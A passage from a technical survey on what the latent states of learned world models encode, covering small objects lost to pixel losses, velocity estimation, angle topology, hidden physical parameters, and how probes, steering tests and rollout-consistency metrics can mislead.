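A change of coordinates scrambles the latent state but keeps all its information, while compression can lose some. A ball may cover so few pixels that encoding it improves the reconstruction by less than the penalty for encoding it, and a single frame doesn't show velocity. The latent state can encode an angle, but one coordinate can't represent the full circle continuously. Some quantities, such as the mass of an object at rest, don't appear in the images at all.

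### Small objects cover few pixels

Squared reconstruction error weights every pixel equally, whatever it shows. Suppose a 64 by 64 greyscale frame, with pixel values between 0 and 1, shows a white ball of 4 pixels on a black background. If the decoder leaves out the ball, the error is $4 \times 1^2 = 4$. If it misses a brightness change of 0.05 over the whole frame, which a viewer would hardly notice, the error is $4096 \times 0.05^2 \approx 10.2$. Drawing the ball in the wrong place, with no overlap, gives an error of 8, twice that of leaving it out. So if the latent state encodes the ball's position only roughly, the decoder minimises its expected error by drawing a faint smear.

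Whether a VAE should encode the ball depends on the decoder's variance $\tau^2$. Leaving the ball out lowers the log-likelihood by $4/(2\tau^2)$, which is 2 nats if $\tau^2 = 1$. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 separate places, its location carries $\log 1024 \approx 6.9$ nats of information, so encoding it adds an average KL penalty of at least 6.9 nats. Encoding the ball therefore improves the VAE's objective only if $\tau^2$ is below about 0.29.

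For a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder, the rule is exact. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, show that the best such VAE is equivalent to probabilistic PCA, which models the data as a linear function of a few standard normal factors plus noise. Consider one principal direction, along which the images have variance $\lambda$. If the decoder multiplies a latent coordinate by $\ell$ in this direction, the model's variance there is $c = \ell^2 + \tau^2$. Up to a constant, the average log-likelihood along the direction is

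$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\log c + \frac{\lambda}{c}\Big).$$

This rises until $c = \lambda$ and then falls. But $c$ cannot be smaller than $\tau^2$, so the optimum is

$$\ell^2 = \lambda - \tau^2 \ \text{ if } \lambda > \tau^2, \qquad \ell = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

When $\ell = 0$, the decoder ignores the coordinate, and the KL term turns the coordinate into pure noise. A linear VAE with a fixed decoder noise variance $\tau^2$ therefore drops every direction in which the images' variance is less than $\tau^2$.

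If the frame's brightness has a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance in that direction is 10.2. Each of the ball's 1,024 places is a separate direction, with a variance of only $4/1024 \approx 0.004$. A nonlinear decoder can draw the ball from two coordinates, which raises the threshold from 0.004 to the 0.29 calculated above, still far below 10.2. According to Lucas and colleagues, many public VAE implementations fix $\tau^2$ at 1. With that setting, both kinds of model would keep the brightness and lose the ball.

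Learning $\tau^2$ helps because training can then lower the noise until more directions pass the threshold, but a linear model with $k$ coordinates still keeps only the $k$ directions of largest variance. In deep VAEs, learning the variance did not remove the problem. Lucas and colleagues trained models with 200 latent coordinates on handwritten digits, and called a coordinate collapsed if its KL penalty was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. With the variance fixed at 10, 90% of coordinates collapsed; 27% did at 1, and none did at 0.01. When the model learned its variance, 74% collapsed if training started from 10 and 23% if it started from 0.01. Some of the collapsed coordinates may have been unnecessary, because digits hardly need 200. On photographs of faces, the trend with a fixed variance was less regular.

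### Do small objects vanish in trained models?

Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, found that small or thin objects often disappeared from Dreamer's reconstructions or turned up in the wrong place. They call this object vanishing and attribute it to the pixel loss. Their agent replaces the decoder's loss with a contrastive objective, which trains the model to match a latent state to the right image among many wrong ones. On Reacher-hard, where a simulated arm must reach a small target, the average score rose from 8 to 868 out of 1,000. On Reacher-easy, which has a larger target, Dreamer scored 947 and the new agent 905.

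Pixel counting predicts this pattern, but the new agent also differed from Dreamer in training on randomly cropped images and using an additional linear dynamics model. Removing the pixel loss was not enough by itself. Without the cropping, the new agent scored 11 on Reacher-hard, and Dreamer with a plain contrastive objective instead of a decoder scored 115.

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They extracted the true positions of objects from the memory of 22 Atari games, froze several encoders that each output 256 numbers, and fitted linear probes. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1.

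| Encoder | Position of small objects | Position of the player's character |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| VAE | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Trained to predict the next frame's pixels | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Contrastive (ST-DIM, their method) | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Trained with the true positions as labels | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Anand and colleagues suggest that pixel-based models do badly on small objects because missing a few pixels adds little to their training loss. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the VAE was no better than an untrained network at locating the player's character either. Linear probes may also have missed positions that the VAE encoded nonlinearly.

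Contrastive objectives lose different information. The game Boxing shows a clock on screen, and a model can tell most frames apart by the clock alone. CPC, an older contrastive method, scored 0.79 on the clock but only 0.19 on the player's horizontal position. The pixel predictor scored 0.27 on the clock and 0.54 on the position.

Newer world models still have trouble with small objects. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents, froze their world models and had an outside policy play Pong inside each one. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's predictions and reversed direction for no reason in those of another model, Simulus. Lu and colleagues then retrained the models on recorded games with an extra loss, the mean squared error over the ball's pixels alone. Because the error is averaged over only those pixels, the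 ball's small size doesn't reduce its influence on this loss. For a ball of 4 pixels in a 64 by 64 frame, the weight they gave the extra loss in DreamerV3 would make each ball pixel count about 100 times as much as before.

They tested the retrained models by training new policies entirely on generated images and then running those policies in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21. The extra loss improved the average score for four of the five models, for example from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3. They used the same score to choose the weight of the extra loss, so the reported gains are somewhat inflated.

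The experiment supports the idea that small objects get too little training signal. It is weaker evidence about latent states, because Lu and colleagues did not probe them, and the dynamics model or the decoder can also lose a ball. DIAMOND improved from −9.6 to −1.0, but it generates frames directly in pixel space, so compression into a latent state cannot explain its errors.

### Velocity needs several frames

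Since a single frame does not show velocity, a model has to estimate it from several. The difference between two frames gives an estimate, but it magnifies any error in position. Suppose the encoder locates a cart with an independent error of 0.01 m in each frame, which is about a third of a pixel if 64 pixels span 2 m. With frames 0.02 s apart, the standard error of the velocity is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.01\ \text{m}}{0.02\ \text{s}} = 0.71\ \text{m/s}.$$

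That is useless for a cart moving at half a metre per second. Estimating acceleration requires three frames and gives an error of 61 m/s², about six times the acceleration due to gravity.

Using more frames reduces the velocity error. Fitting a straight line to ten frames gives an error of 0.055 m/s, but the slope is the velocity at the middle of the window, 0.09 s before the latest frame. If the cart accelerates at 5 m/s², its velocity has changed by 0.45 m/s since then. Correcting for this change requires a model of the dynamics, which a recurrent memory can in principle provide.

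Training may do little to make the memory store velocity precisely. PlaNet's encoder receives every new frame, so the model can reconstruct the cart without storing its velocity. Only the KL term, which compares the encoder's output with the prediction, rewards storing it. At 1 m/s, the cart moves less than a pixel between frames. A model that ignores this motion makes small errors one step ahead, but after ten steps without images its predicted position is off by 0.2 m, or about 6 pixels. The next section covers experiments that supply the velocity to the encoder directly.

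A decoder sometimes helps preserve velocity. In the Cheetah-run task, the camera follows the robot, so the robot's forward speed is visible mainly from the floor sliding past. The floor covers many pixels, so leaving it out would greatly increase the reconstruction loss. Okada and Taniguchi's agent without the reconstruction loss lost the floor's chequered pattern and scored 566, while Dreamer scored 781.

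### An angle does not fit on a line

An angle of 359 degrees is next to an angle of 0, and no single coordinate can represent this. Let $f$ be any continuous function that assigns a number to each angle, and define

$$g(\theta) = f(\theta) - f(\theta + 180^\circ).$$

$g$ has the opposite sign half a turn later, because $g(\theta + 180^\circ) = -g(\theta)$. Since $g$ is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that angle, $f$ gives the same number to two opposite positions of the pendulum.

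Standard neural networks are continuous, so an encoder with one latent coordinate cannot avoid this. Suppose the coordinate equals the pendulum's angle from −179 to 179 degrees, with 0 being the hanging position. Over the remaining 2 degrees, the coordinate must return from 179 to −179, passing through 0. A pendulum at or near upright therefore gets the same latent value as a hanging one, which is especially harmful for a controller that has to balance the pendulum upright.

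The pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ solves the problem by placing the angles on a ring. De Haan and Falorsi (2018) generalise this in *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding*. An $n$-dimensional sphere fits into $n+1$ coordinates, and dividing a vector by its length puts it back on the sphere. The extra coordinate has a drawback, as Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues (2018) explain in *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding*. A Gaussian prior has its highest density at the centre of the ring, which corresponds to no angle. Moving towards or away from the centre either leaves the decoded picture unchanged or turns it into one that no pendulum could produce. A rollout can end up at the centre, for instance if the model averages two opposite angles.

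The pendulum's full state, angle and velocity together, does fit continuously and one-to-one into two coordinates:

$$(e^{\omega}\cos\theta,\ e^{\omega}\sin\theta),$$

with $\omega$ in suitable units. The direction from the origin gives the angle and the distance gives the velocity, but neither coordinate is an angle or a velocity. An engineer might count two state variables and give the model exactly two latents. If the pendulum swings all the way round, this choice rules out a latent state with the angle in one coordinate and the velocity in the other. With three latents, the model could at least use $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \omega)$.

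Orientation in three dimensions is harder to represent. An object can rotate in three independent ways, but three coordinates can't represent every orientation continuously and one-to-one. Falorsi and colleagues trained VAEs on images of a rotating coloured cube and found that standard Gaussian latents jumped as the cube turned smoothly. Quaternions, a common way to describe rotations with four numbers, don't solve this, because two opposite quaternions describe the same rotation. De Haan and Falorsi show that an encoder can succeed by outputting six numbers as two vectors and converting them into a rotation with a fixed formula.

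None of this applies to a pendulum that never swings over the top, because its angles fit on a line. A later section covers the theory of recovering states from such curved spaces.

### Different states can produce the same image

If two physical states produce the same image, an encoder that reads one frame must give them the same latent state. Whether more frames would help distinguish the states depends on why their images are the same.

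When a ball rolls behind a wall, earlier frames show where it went in and how fast, so a model with memory can keep track of it, provided the ball doesn't hit anything back there. But a plain disc spinning about its centre looks the same at every angle, so no number of frames reveals its spin until it touches something. Painting a dot on the disc would make the spin visible without changing the physics.

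Size and distance are also hard to separate. In a simple camera, an object of width $D$ at distance $Z$ appears $FD/Z$ pixels wide, where $F$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With $F = 64$, a 10 cm ball at 1 m and a 20 cm ball at 2 m both appear 6.4 pixels wide. If both fall for 0.2 s, each drops by about 0.2 m, which is 12.6 pixels for the near ball and 6.3 for the far one. These different drops distinguish the balls because gravity accelerates both equally. But the images contain no unit of length, so the model need not measure distance in metres.

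Some physical parameters show only in motion, and then only in certain motions. For a pendulum with its mass $m$ at the end of a light rod of length $L$, and no friction, the equation of motion is

$$\ddot\theta = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta + \frac{a}{mL^2},$$

where $a$ is the motor's torque and $g$ is now the acceleration due to gravity. If the motor is off, the mass drops out of the equation. No video of the freely swinging pendulum can reveal it, however long the video is.

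With the motor on, the mass does affect the images, but the effect builds up slowly. Suppose two pendulums with 1 m rods and masses of 1 kg and 2 kg hang at rest, and a motor applies a torque of 1 N m to each. If the rods appear 20 pixels long, the positions of their tips differ by 0.002 pixels after one frame and by about 2 pixels after a second. A model trained on short clips would therefore have almost no evidence of the mass. If the model receives motor commands in arbitrary units, even long clips determine only the ratio of torque to mass, because doubling both gives the same video.

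### Is the information absent, discarded or tangled?

When a probe fails, the images may not contain the quantity, training may have discarded it, or the latent state may contain it in a form that the probe cannot extract. To separate these cases, a researcher can train a network with labels to predict the quantity from the same frames that the encoder received, and compare its accuracy with that of probes on the latent state. For the positions of small objects in Atari games, Anand and colleagues' label-trained encoder scored 0.66, while a linear probe on the VAE's latents scored 0.18. The frames therefore contained much more information about these positions than the linear probe could extract. A researcher would need a nonlinear probe to tell whether the VAE had discarded the positions or encoded them nonlinearly.

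| Example | Network trained on frames with labels | Nonlinear probe on latents | Linear probe on latents | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin of a plain disc | Fails | Fails | Fails | Absent from the images |
| Ball that the encoder ignored | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Discarded |
| Position in the twisted latents described earlier | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Tangled |

No probe can recover a quantity that the encoder discarded, so the training has to change, for example by giving more weight to the ball. A quantity that is absent from the data requires different data, which could be collected with more frames, a second camera or a motor that pushes the pendulum.

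Real results are harder to interpret than the table implies. A network trained with labels may fail because it had too few examples, so its failure doesn't prove that the information is absent. A probe can also appear to recover information that the image doesn't contain. If the heavier balls in the training data are also larger, a probe can predict mass from a single still image by measuring size, but it will be wrong about a large, light ball.

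## What do tests find in the latent states of trained models?

Probes recover the positions of objects from most trained world models with small errors. They recover velocities less accurately, and physical parameters such as stiffness only if the training objective made those parameters useful for prediction. A probe also tests only one moment, and within a second the same model's predictions can drift far from what happens. A quantity that a probe recovers easily may hardly affect those predictions.

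### How much of a score is due to the probe?

A probe is a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned to compute rather than what the latent state made easy to extract. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in language models by giving every word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and training probes to predict the labels. Since the labels are random, the network cannot have encoded them, and a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. When predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy.

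*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines, but objects that the best model for such a control task simply memorises the labels. This objection matters even more for images, because memorised labels help on test data only when inputs recur, as words do. Video frames hardly ever recur exactly, so no probe, however large, can predict random labels on new frames. Shuffling image labels therefore shows how a probe scores when there is nothing to learn, but not how much a probe can work out by itself.

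To measure what training contributed, a researcher can train the same probe on raw pixels or on the latents of an untrained network. If a probe finds a pendulum's angle in raw pixels, its success on trained latents shows only that training kept the information, not that training made the angle easier to extract.

### Positions in two Atari world models

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, ran all of these controls on two world models that play the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS encodes each frame with a VQ-VAE as a 4 by 4 grid of codes, and a transformer predicts the next codes. DIAMOND has no compact latent state, so Zhang probed the internal layers of its network. The probes used 10,000 frames per game, with true positions from the console's memory. These are the R-squared values for Breakout, each from the best layer:

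| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

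The almost perfect result for the paddle is weak evidence of what the models learned, because a linear probe on the raw pixels does just as well.

The pixel baseline for the ball is doubtful, so the ball may not be the better evidence it appears to be. A score as far below 0 as −1.31 means that the probe overfitted, which is easy with only 8,000 training frames of 12,288 numbers each. When a bright ball moves over a constant background, its horizontal position is a linear function of the pixels, which can be computed by multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number and adding up the results. Bricks and the paddle complicate this, but with more frames or a stronger penalty on large weights, the pixel probe would probably have scored much better. The scores of the untrained network have the same problem.

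If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, an R-squared of 0.85 corresponds to a typical error of $\sqrt{(1-0.85)/12}$, or 11% of the range. For the ball's height, where the R-squared is 0.58, the error is 19%, and the nonlinear probe hardly improves on that. Both models did better in Pong, where linear probes scored 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Zhang attributes this to the simpler scene. The study did not probe velocities.

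In IRIS, the position information comes from the autoencoder, a VQ-VAE. Its encoder scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised this by only 0.02. In DIAMOND, the result depends heavily on the layer. One late layer encoded the ball nonlinearly, scoring −0.27 with a linear probe and 0.91 with a nonlinear one.

### Does the model use what the probe recovers?

A probe can recover information that the model never uses for its predictions. To test for this, Zhang changed the activations $h$ in the fifth layer of IRIS's transformer to

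$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w,$$

where $\hat w$ is the direction of the probe's weights, scaled to length 1. Zhang then measured how far the predicted distribution over the next codes moved, as a KL divergence. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 between $|\alpha|$ and the divergence for each position in Breakout. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions.

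The correlation does not support that conclusion. The divergence is zero without a shift and is never negative, so for small shifts in any direction it grows as $c\,\alpha^2$, where $c$ depends on the direction. If the values of $|\alpha|$ are evenly spread between zero and some maximum, the correlation between $|\alpha|$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15}/4 \approx 0.97$. Almost any direction that affects the predictions, including a random one, would therefore give the reported figure.

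The size of the effect is more informative than the correlation. At $\alpha = 40$, shifting the latent state along the paddle's direction produced a divergence of 0.033, while shifting it along the ball's produced about 0.002. But Zhang does not report the effect of shifts of the same length in random directions, so it is unclear whether 0.002 is more than a random shift would produce.

A convincing test would also check how the prediction changes. If a shift should move the ball five pixels to the right, the ball should be five pixels further right in the predicted frame, and nothing else should change. The probe's weights may be the wrong direction for such a shift. Suppose a latent state is $(p+n,\ n)$, where $p$ is a position and $n$ is something unrelated. The best linear probe for $p$ subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are $(1,-1)$. Shifting the latent state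 by $(1,-1)$ raises $p$ by 2, but it also lowers $n$ by 1. Changing $p$ alone requires a shift along $(1,0)$.

### What do JEPAs encode?

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, probed the JEPA of that name. In their main test, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a plane. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, repeated the test on a variant that predicts the latents after one to five steps directly, without feeding its own predictions back in. Both papers report the correlation between predicted and true values:

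| Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear | LeWorldModel, nonlinear | Fast LeWorldModel, linear | Fast LeWorldModel, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Block's position | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Block's angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.828 | 0.995 |

The newer model looks worse at encoding the block's angle when tested with a linear probe, but better with a nonlinear probe, where the mean squared error falls from 0.021 to 0.009. Its latent predictions over 50 environment steps were also more accurate on all four tasks that Gao and Xu tried. The extra training on longer horizons seems to have made the encoding of the angle more precise but less linear.

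A probe's predictions can correlate strongly with the true values and still be inaccurate, because correlation ignores errors of scale and offset. DINO-WM, which learns dynamics on top of a large frozen image encoder, reached a linear correlation of 0.977 for the agent's position, compared with 0.974 for LeWorldModel. But DINO-WM's mean squared error was 1.888, while LeWorldModel's was 0.052.

Maes and colleagues found clearer gaps in what probes could recover from LeWorldModel's latents when they tested it on a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. A linear probe predicted the cube's position with a correlation of 0.997. For the velocities of the arm's joints, the correlation was only 0.095 with a linear probe and 0.386 with a nonlinear one. For the cube's rotation about the vertical axis, it was 0.062 with a linear probe and 0.164 with a nonlinear one. These low correlations are unsurprising,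 because the encoder reads one frame at a time, which doesn't show velocity, and a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn.

DINO-WM's high score for joint velocity, 0.852 with a nonlinear probe, is harder to explain. Maes and colleagues credit the encoder's training on about 124 million images, but that encoder takes only still images as input. The data came from a scripted controller, so the arm's pose probably indicates which part of the script the arm is carrying out, and therefore how fast it is moving. If so, the probe would fail on an arm that moves differently.

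Models with more decodable latent states did not always plan better either. In a navigation task with two rooms, linear probes for the agent's position reached a correlation of 0.996 for both LeWorldModel and PLDM, an earlier JEPA, but only 0.824 for DINO-WM. Yet DINO-WM planned best, with a success rate of 100%, compared with 97% for PLDM and 87% for LeWorldModel, according to Gao and Xu.

Maes and colleagues also measured surprise, the difference between the predicted and the actual future. LeWorldModel's surprise rose significantly in all three environments when objects jumped to random places, but not when an object changed colour. This shows that the latents depend more on position than on colour. It is weak evidence of physical understanding, because surprise would also rise after a jump in a model that always predicted that nothing moves.

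In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used similar probes on every layer of two large video encoders, V-JEPA 2, which predicts embeddings, and VideoMAE V2, which reconstructs hidden pixels. Some probes took features averaged over the whole video, while others kept its patches separate, because averaging can hide where and when something moves. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applied their layer-by-layer method to a 12-layer VideoMAE. A probe that separates physically possible from impossible videos worked best at layer 5, so the last layer is not always the best one to probe. However, telling possible from impossible videos differs from recovering a velocity, and these encoders do not take actions as input.

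### Do predicted latents match what happens?

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested how well predicted latents match encoded ones, using latent rollout consistency (LRC). Each prediction started at the beginning of an episode and used the recorded actions. For each latent coordinate $j$, they computed an R-squared across episodes after $H$ steps, $R_j^2(H)$, and then averaged the coordinates with weights equal to their variances $V_j$:

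$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = \frac{\sum_j V_j\,R_j^2(H)}{\sum_j V_j}.$$

A perfect model has an LRC of 100% at every horizon, but an imperfect model's LRC depends on the coordinates of its latent state. Suppose a latent state has one coordinate for position and one for velocity, with equal variances. If the model predicts them with R-squared values of 0.98 and 0.20, its LRC is 59%. If we double the scale of the position coordinate and adjust the rest of the model to match, the predictions stay the same, but the LRC rises to 82%. A small difference in LRC between two kinds of model is therefore weak evidence that one predicts better than the other.

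Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, which has no decoder and learns its latents from rewards and latent prediction. For each of three simulated tasks, they trained one version of each model on images and another on the true physical state. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-joint arm. In all three, the predictions of the image-based versions deteriorated faster than those of the state-based versions and approached the accuracy of assuming that nothing changes.

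For CartPole, the table gives the LRC after 10 steps and the velocity error of a nonlinear probe, both in percent. A velocity error of 100% equals that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

| Input to the model | DreamerV3: LRC / error | TD-MPC2: LRC / error | LeWorldModel: LRC / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2 / 2.3 | 97.4 / 1.2 | 100.0 / 0.7 |
| Images | 63.8 / 9.5 | 29.6 / 11.5 | 96.7 / 10.2 |
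| Images and true velocities | 37.9 / 8.1 | 80.8 / 1.9 | 99.6 / 1.3 |
| One image | not tested | 27.7 / 130.6 | 79.4 / 130.4 |
| One image and true velocities | not tested | 79.5 / 1.8 | 99.3 / 1.3 |

TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel normally receive three frames, while DreamerV3 relies on its memory. LeWorldModel encodes each frame separately, so its velocity probe received three consecutive latents.

Across all tasks, position errors were 0 to 7% in most conditions, with little difference between models trained on images and those trained on true states. Velocity errors were 3 to 22%, and the models trained on true states did much better. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities as extra input raised its LRC from 29.6% to 80.8%. The model received no velocities during prediction, so it had to update them itself. This is good evidence that poor velocity estimates caused much of TD-MPC2's drift.

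The velocities did not help DreamerV3. Its LRC after 10 steps fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, although the paper describes them as having no effect on it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the cause is a mismatch in the design, because the velocities reach the part of the model that encodes observations but not the part that makes predictions without observations.

In the row for a single image, LeWorldModel still scored 79.4% on LRC, although its latents contained no usable information about velocity. This was possible because much of the variation in position over 10 steps comes from where the cart and the pole started. A high LRC score therefore doesn't show that the latents contain velocity, and a probe is needed to check.

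### High reward with poor predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that agents can solve a task with a world model that predicts badly. On CartPole, TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 865 when given one image and the true velocities, almost as much as the 878 it earned when given the true state. But after 30 steps, the LRC of the image version was 5.0%, compared with 83.4% for the true-state version.

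The paper gives the length of these 30 steps as 0.6 seconds in one place and 0.3 seconds in another. The 0.6-second figure fits its stated step length of 0.02 seconds. The 0.3-second figure probably comes from counting simulator steps, two of which make up one agent step. The rewards support this explanation, because the simulator gives a reward of at most 1 per step and the agents earned more than 800 in 500 steps.

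TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 can succeed despite such errors in the latent dynamics because they also learn a policy and a value function, which estimates future reward. These networks use new observations at every step, so they can compensate for the errors. LeWorldModel has neither network and has to plan with its predictions alone. On CartPole, it scored 757 with the true state but only 151 with images, even though its LRC after 10 steps was 96.7%. Accurate short predictions are not enough because swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps.

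The test episodes came from a random policy, which weakens the comparison between the models. LeWorldModel had trained on a mixture of random and expert episodes, while TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 had trained on episodes from their own policies, which improved during training. Those two models may therefore have poor LRC partly because the test situations were unfamiliar. But unfamiliarity is unlikely to fully explain the result, because the versions with the true state were tested on the same episodes and scored above 95% after 10 steps.

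Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also created failures artificially, using the true CartPole simulator as the model. When they kept the dynamics exact but added noise to the encoder, LRC fell sharply while probe scores stayed high, and the reward could stay high too. A low LRC therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned the wrong dynamics. The model may be applying correct dynamics to a slightly wrong starting state.

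### The same information in harder coordinates

Missing velocities did not explain the whole gap, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested whether the form of the input matters when no information is missing. They passed CartPole's five state variables through up to three fixed, invertible layers and trained new models on the outputs. Each layer multiplies the variables by a matrix, and a nonlinear function between layers shrinks negative values to a fifth of their size.

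LeWorldModel solved the task with zero layers or one, but failed with two or three. A single layer makes the transformation linear, so the model failed only when the transformation was nonlinear. The position error of a nonlinear probe rose from about 0.5% with one layer to more than 1.5% with two.

This qualifies the earlier argument that a model can store the physical state in any coordinates and still predict equally well. Training finds some of these models more easily than others. If the input already mixes the physical quantities nonlinearly, as an image does, the model may never reach the accuracy that the information in the input allows. But the experiment used only one random transformation for each number of layers, so it does not show how common such failures are.

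### Can probes recover hidden parameters?

A model's latent state may lack a physical parameter because the observations don't reveal it or because the model discards it. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated environment called PokeWorld to distinguish these cases. A robot finger pushes an object whose mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and stiffness $k$ vary between episodes but don't affect its appearance. Drag slows a gliding object, mass determines how much a push accelerates it, and stiffness mainly affects how sharply the contact force peaks.

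Tan and colleagues trained JEPAs that differed only in their inputs and prediction targets. All received images and predicted future embeddings. Some also received touch and the finger's own motion as inputs, some predicted these signals, and some did both. As a reference, the researchers used labels to train a recurrent network to estimate each parameter from all the sensor data. The table gives R-squared values on stretches of video that include contact. The JEPAs' values come from linear probes.

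| Inputs | Targets besides embeddings | Stiffness | Mass | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | None | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Images | Touch | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Images | Touch, finger motion | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | Touch, finger motion | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Reference network with labels | | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

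Stiffness could be decoded from the latent state of a model trained to predict touch, even when its only input was images, but not from that of a model that received touch as an input without having to predict it. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. With a squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given the latent state, so encoding a parameter reduces the loss only if it changes that average for some target. Stiffness hardly changes how the object moves, but it does change the peak force.

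Another experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this explanation. When they reduced the weight of contact frames in the touch loss from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the score for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. The effect also appeared outside JEPAs. When the model reconstructed pixels instead of predicting embeddings, the score was 0.57 if it also predicted touch and −0.01 if it only received and reconstructed images, although Tan and colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

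In the study, a model that received only images and actions scored 0.43 for stiffness, while a reference network trained with labels scored −0.03. The reference network received the actions and the object's trajectory extracted from the images, but not the images themselves. The images also show the finger, whose recoil depends on the contact force, so the reference score is not an upper limit for the model.

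Nonlinear probes can also fail. For the model that used touch only as an input, a linear probe recovered mass with a score of 0.21, while a small neural network scored 0.00. A neural network can represent any linear function, so the information was there, but training the probe failed to find it.

How far ahead a model predicts also affects how well a probe can recover velocity. In models that used only images, the probe's R-squared was 0.30 when the model predicted one step ahead and 0.64 when it also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead.

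Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings of a real robot arm. The probe could not recover the current force at all from a model that received force readings but was trained to predict only image embeddings (R-squared −0.16). When the model was also trained to predict force and the arm's pose, the probe's R-squared was 0.88. An untrained network with the same inputs gave 0.91, so the force was easy to extract before training. Training on image embeddings alone made it inaccessible to the probe, and adding the other targets prevented this loss.

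### Decodable and used are different things

Tan and colleagues also measured whether a model's forecasts depend on a parameter as the real physics does. They fitted one regression to the model's forecasts and one to the simulator's outcomes, holding the starting state and the other parameters constant, and took the ratio of the two slopes:

$$S = \frac{\text{change in the forecast per unit of the parameter}}{\text{change in the true outcome per unit of the parameter}}.$$

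A ratio of 1 means that the forecast responds correctly, and 0 means that it ignores the parameter.

For free glides, $S$ was 1.04 for drag in the model that received and predicted all signals, so its forecasts depended on drag almost exactly as they should. Yet linear probes recovered drag from its latents far less accurately than the labelled network did. This is possible because the model can forecast motion without encoding drag itself. An object with speed $v$ travels a distance of $v(1-e^{-\gamma T})/\gamma$ in time $T$. Over the forecast's 0.8 seconds, an object with speed 0.6 and drag 1 travels 0.33 units, and so does one with speed 0.9 and drag 2.3. A latent state could encode the current speed and the distance travelled during the forecast, which together determine drag, but only through a nonlinear formula.

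However, the model does not seem to carry information about drag over to other situations. In another test, where the finger pushed the object until the forecast began and then withdrew, $S$ was about −0.03. During a glide, the recent frames show the object slowing down, and the model can extend that trend. The frames just after a push do not show this slowing, so the model would have to use information about drag from earlier in the episode.

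The opposite mismatch also occurred. Tan and colleagues trained a model with extra targets, computed from the simulator's state, in which each parameter appears linearly. Linear probes then recovered drag from glides almost perfectly, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

The same additional targets raised the probe's score for mass from 0.10 to 0.48. The slope ratio for the predicted effect of a push rose only from 0.05 to 0.23, and the error of that prediction did not improve, going from 0.68 to 0.72 on a scale where predicting no effect gives an error of 1. Always predicting the average effect of a push would have given an error of 0.51. Even a model that received the true parameters as inputs had an error of 0.65.

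To find the cause, Tan and colleagues froze the models and trained new final layers to predict the future. Training these layers directly on the effect of a push reduced the error from 0.34 to 0.19 for the model with additional targets. The error also fell to 0.19 for the model without them, but the predicted effect still hardly depended on mass (slope ratio 0.06). So a model can have a low overall error without using mass, and its prediction layers may not use mass even when the latent state encodes it.

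### Why some studies look more encouraging than others

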